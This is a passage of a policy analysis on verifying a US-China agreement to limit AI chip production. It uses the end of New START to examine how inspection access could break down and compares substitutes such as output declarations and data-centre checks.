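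China's greatest need is protection from sanctions. The agreement could bar governments from using inspectors' findings for export controls, but American officials could not forget what they had read, and Beijing would blame the inspectors for every new blacklisting. American criminal law offers a partial solution. Prosecutors who force a witness to testify under immunity may not use the testimony against that witness, and if they later bring charges, they must prove that their evidence came from elsewhere. Washington could agree to prove the same to a neutral panel before penalising an inspected plant, though its intelligence agencies would strongly oppose showing their evidence. Members of Congress would also complain that SMIC could keep smuggled machines by declaring them, so the rule could cover only machines already in place. China would need to accept the same restriction, since it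 could use what it learned about TSMC's or Micron's suppliers to put pressure on them.

Making the findings less damaging would be simpler. If Washington licensed spare parts and servicing for machines in monitored Chinese fabs, and stopped pressing its allies to withdraw their own parts and servicing, SMIC would have less to fear from an inspector who saw those machines. The licences would lapse if the fab stopped admitting inspectors. This is a narrower concession than selling China new tools, and some powerful companies would like it. The three largest American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment in 2024, according to McGuire. Japan would benefit because Tokyo Electron would no longer have to fear losing its servicing business in China.

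McGuire would surely oppose this concession, because he wants to stop allied servicing so that China's existing 7 nm production declines. Many in Congress agree with him. The concession would also keep more Chinese fabs running, so inspectors would have more chips to count. But it is the most promising of these remedies, because it deals with the cause of China's largest loss and Washington could withdraw it quickly.

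### How Chinese progress would change the balance

The value of that offer depends on how long China needs foreign machines. In late 2025 McGuire judged that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than 90 nm, a technology from 2004. ASML's chief executive had estimated that China was 10 to 15 years away from matching the company's best machines. China has been preparing for tighter controls by buying ASML's older machines. It bought 90 immersion lithography machines from the company in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. A stockpile protects SMIC from a ban on sales, but the machines still need parts and engineers.

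If China learned to make and maintain its own tools, inspections would expose it to fewer sanctions. But it would have more technology to protect, and SMIC might start to object to visitors for the same reasons as TSMC. China would probably also have more plants on the list and a larger share of the world's output, so the burdens on the two sides would look more alike. Washington would have a stronger reason to want an agreement, because its export controls would no longer hold China back.

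Progress in tools may not necessarily close the gap in chips soon. McGuire and Feith both expect Nvidia's lead over Huawei to keep growing through 2027. While the lead is so large, a limit on computing power restrains the United States more than China, which gives Beijing a reason to accept one early. But Chinese fabs are most vulnerable to sanctions in these years, so Beijing would want the guarantee on parts and servicing to take effect before it makes its first declaration.

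## How access could break down, and what could replace it

Even if Beijing received that guarantee, inspections could stop after they had begun. This happened under New START.

### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two countries agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Washington tried to restart them in 2022, but on 9 August Moscow barred American inspectors from its bases, saying that the United States was obstructing Russian inspectors, SpaceWar reported. Western sanctions had made it hard for Russian inspectors to get visas and flights, so Moscow complained that access was unequal.

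In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States also barred Russian inspectors from its bases, according to NTI's *The End of New START*.

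Washington lost four kinds of information:

- Russia's twice-yearly declarations of its warheads, including the number at each missile and submarine base
- notices of missiles entering or leaving service
- the right to choose up to ten missiles a year and count the warheads on them
- flight data from missile tests

American intelligence could still detect large changes. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. If Russia had declared 1,300, the same intelligence would probably have been enough to rule out a violation.

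Russia lost American data too, but it could still read American budgets and congressional reports, which are much more detailed than anything Moscow publishes. China would have a similar advantage if fab inspections stopped, because TSMC publishes far more than SMIC.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again, because it allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that President Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" on the day the treaty expired. By December no negotiations had begun. Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according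 to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Inspections stopped in 2020, the two countries stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the limits ended in 2026. The temporary pause in inspections became permanent without either government having to withdraw from the treaty.

### How quickly a chip count would become unreliable

A chip count would probably become unreliable much faster than a warhead count. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading hundreds of extra warheads onto American submarines would take many months, although loading bombers could take only days or weeks. The packaging plant in the earlier example ships 90,000 new chips every month.

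If inspectors left, they would still know how many chips the plants had made before. A die takes at least nine weeks to become a finished chip after leaving the logic fab, so any chip finished in the next nine weeks would come from a die that had already left the fab. If the inspectors had counted all of those dies, including those in storage, they would also know the most chips that the packaging plants could finish in that time.

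After that, outsiders would have to estimate. Epoch AI's range for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 was about 7% either side of its midpoint. At the example plant, an error of that size would be 6,300 chips for each month without access, about the same as the inspectors' margin of error for a full year with access (about 6,000 chips).

The problem would be worse in China. If outsiders could estimate a Chinese plant's output only to within 50%, a plant a quarter of the size would add about 11,000 chips a month to the uncertainty in the count. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a break in access of up to two months would do little harm, while a break of a year could make the count useless.

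### Four ways to lose access

An accusation of spying against one inspector would probably do the least damage. The host would inform the other side through an expulsion notice or news of an arrest. Cameras and exit counters would keep running, so the count could stay reliable for several months, until the next stock check was due.

The host should be able to expel an inspector without proving anything, as long as it admits a replacement from an approved list within a week. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government reject inspectors in advance, but not once it has received notice of a particular inspection. For challenge inspections, Scher and colleagues would require both the host and the accusing government to approve the team. A host could then stall by approving nobody, so the rules would need to limit rejections.

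The agency should also decide in advance what to do if a host expels all inspectors of one nationality. When Iraq expelled the American members of the UN weapons inspection teams in November 1997, the UN withdrew most of the others. They returned about a week later, after Russian mediation.

A plant could also refuse or delay entry. The agency would know within hours and should tell both governments at once. The reason might be innocent, such as a gas leak. If inspectors still had access to the plant's suppliers, the count could remain fairly good for months, because deliveries of HBM limit how many chips a plant can package. If the suppliers also refused access, the count would be reliable for only about nine weeks.

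Under the Scher draft, a government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It must allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A fab agreement would need a rule closer to that, with the decision made by a board that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled.

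A refusal should also bring a penalty, even if no one can prove that the plant cheated. After five days, the agency could assume that the plant was running at full capacity and count that output against its government's limit. If a plant that normally made 90,000 chips a month could make 110,000, each month of refusal would use up an extra 20,000 chips of the limit. This is milder than the halt in production that Scher and colleagues propose, so governments might be more willing to enforce it. An agreement that only tracked chips would have no limit to count against, so buyers would have to refuse the plant's chips instead.

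New export controls could lead China to close all its plants to inspectors at once. Washington would have some warning, because it would have published the new rule itself and Beijing would probably denounce it before cancelling any visits. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Beijing could also suspend fab inspections, even if the agreement allowed the new controls. Without exit counters, the count would stay reliable for about nine weeks after inspections stopped.

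A fixed suspension period could contain this kind of dispute. Either government could stop visits for up to 60 days, once a year, while exit counters and nightly records continued. During that time, a neutral panel would decide whether the new controls broke the agreement. Visits would then resume automatically unless the government gave formal notice of withdrawal, which takes 12 months under the Scher draft. Beijing could protest publicly without ending the agreement, and a pause could not become permanent by default, as it did under New START. The other government should keep sending its data during the 60 days. Washington withheld its New START data in 2023 after Russia stopped sharing first. It had a reasonable case for doing so, but withholding the data did not bring the inspectors back.

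A military crisis over Taiwan would be the hardest disruption to contain. The first signs would probably be shipping warnings and cancelled flights, and the agency might evacuate its inspectors before any government refused them entry. Inspections in China could stop in the same week. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China held military exercises around Taiwan and cut off several military and climate talks with the United States.

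In a blockade of Taiwan, the agency would lose access to five of the 12 likely sites outside China, including those that do most CoWoS packaging. Exit counters could keep reporting as long as the power and internet cables worked. If the counters stopped reporting, inspectors would have at most nine weeks of reliable figures, and less if the plants' own records also stopped. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade would also reduce chip production.

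A neutral body outside Taiwan should keep copies of the count records so inspectors could resume where they left off. It should release only monthly totals, and it should not hold floor plans or process data. Under the Scher draft, the Technical Body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. In a crisis, Beijing could then have detailed records of plants on an island it was threatening.

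Under the draft's rule against unmonitored production, TSMC would also have to stop making AI chips if Chinese exercises drove the inspectors out. The agreement should instead let the plants keep working during an evacuation, with the finished chips either held in sealed storage or counted by inspectors on arrival abroad. These rules might preserve the agreement through a crisis of a few weeks, though no rule is likely to do so in a war.

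### If the parties never agree on equal access

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon. It suggests that governments could instead help one another's satellites count missiles and bombers. Satellites could spot a new fab under construction but could not count the chips it makes, so a compute agreement would need other substitutes for on-site inspection.

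| Substitute | Confidence lost | Who gains | Does it avoid the Taiwan problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations checked against accounts and customs data | Most of it for China, less for TSMC | Beijing, which keeps SMIC closed | Mostly |
| Monitoring only packaging plants | Dies and HBM that go elsewhere | Owners of logic fabs, including SMIC | No |
| Each side monitors its own bloc | Most of Washington's independent check on China, and Beijing's on everyone else | Companies worried about foreign inspectors | Partly |
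| Checking chips at data centres | The total number of chips made | Taiwan, South Korea and the chipmakers | Almost entirely |

Exchanging declarations would be the easiest option to start. Governments would report monthly output, and analysts would compare the reports with company accounts and trade statistics. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge them, and as sufficient alone only against violators of low to moderate sophistication. A government would be much more capable than such violators.

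The method would work better for TSMC than for SMIC. Customs data would not cover chips that SMIC makes for Huawei and Huawei installs in China, because those chips never cross a border. Washington would also know more about TSMC than Beijing would, since American export rules already require chip manufacturers to report quarterly on some of the chip designers they work for. If Taiwan published its figures, as it already does with trade statistics, Taipei and Beijing would not have to exchange anything directly.

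Monitoring only packaging plants would keep inspectors out of the logic fabs, where the most valuable recipes are. SMIC would protect its own recipes and also reveal less to American officials about its restricted machines. The inspectors would have a good count of chips from the plants they knew about, but they could miss an undeclared plant. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991.

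Substituting an agreement limited to packaging would make the Taiwan problem worse, because it would depend even more on access to Taiwan. All five Taiwanese sites on the possible list do some packaging, while TSMC's Phoenix site so far makes only logic dies.

If each side monitored the fabs in its own bloc, the United States and its partners would inspect TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, China would inspect its own plants, and the two sides would exchange results. Euratom is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union objected in the 1960s that Euratom's members would be inspecting themselves, and under a 1973 agreement the IAEA began to verify Euratom's findings. Without a similar outside check, each side would have to rely almost entirely on the other's reports.

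Washington would probably lose more confidence than Beijing, because all the Chinese results would come from one government. Taipei could work with Washington through their unofficial offices, and Beijing would not have to sign anything with Taiwan. But Beijing would object to an agreement that placed Taiwan in an American bloc, so the text would have to list companies instead of territories.

Checking chips at data centres would avoid nearly all of this, because both the United States and China have large data centres they could open to inspectors. The burden would fall on cloud and AI companies instead of chipmakers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments gave them physical access. Owners could also prove they still had a particular chip by sending it to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours of a request. *Near-Term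 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as highly effective.

Tools for checking what the chips are doing are less ready. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes its own pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips and another company's tests on a few more. An agreement that only limited the number of chips could start without these tools.

The main weakness is that inspectors would not know how many chips to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million AI chips to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Checking the locations of known chips would also miss new ones in transit or in warehouses, because the method works only once chips are installed.

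The best substitute is probably to combine data-centre checks with declarations of output. If governments declared that their plants had made 1 million chips in a quarter, and inspectors found 950,000 in data centres and 30,000 in storage, someone would have to explain the other 20,000. The comparison would expose many honest mistakes and some cheating, although two false figures could still agree.

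This would suit a loose limit better than a strict one. If companies planned to make 10 million chips in a year, a cap of 11 million would leave room for a 7% error, while a cap of 10 million would leave none, the same problem Washington had with Russia's 1,549 warheads. Chinese output is much harder to estimate, and a cap loose enough to allow for a 50% error would hardly restrain anyone. Washington would therefore need much better access to Chinese data centres to make up for being shut out of SMIC.
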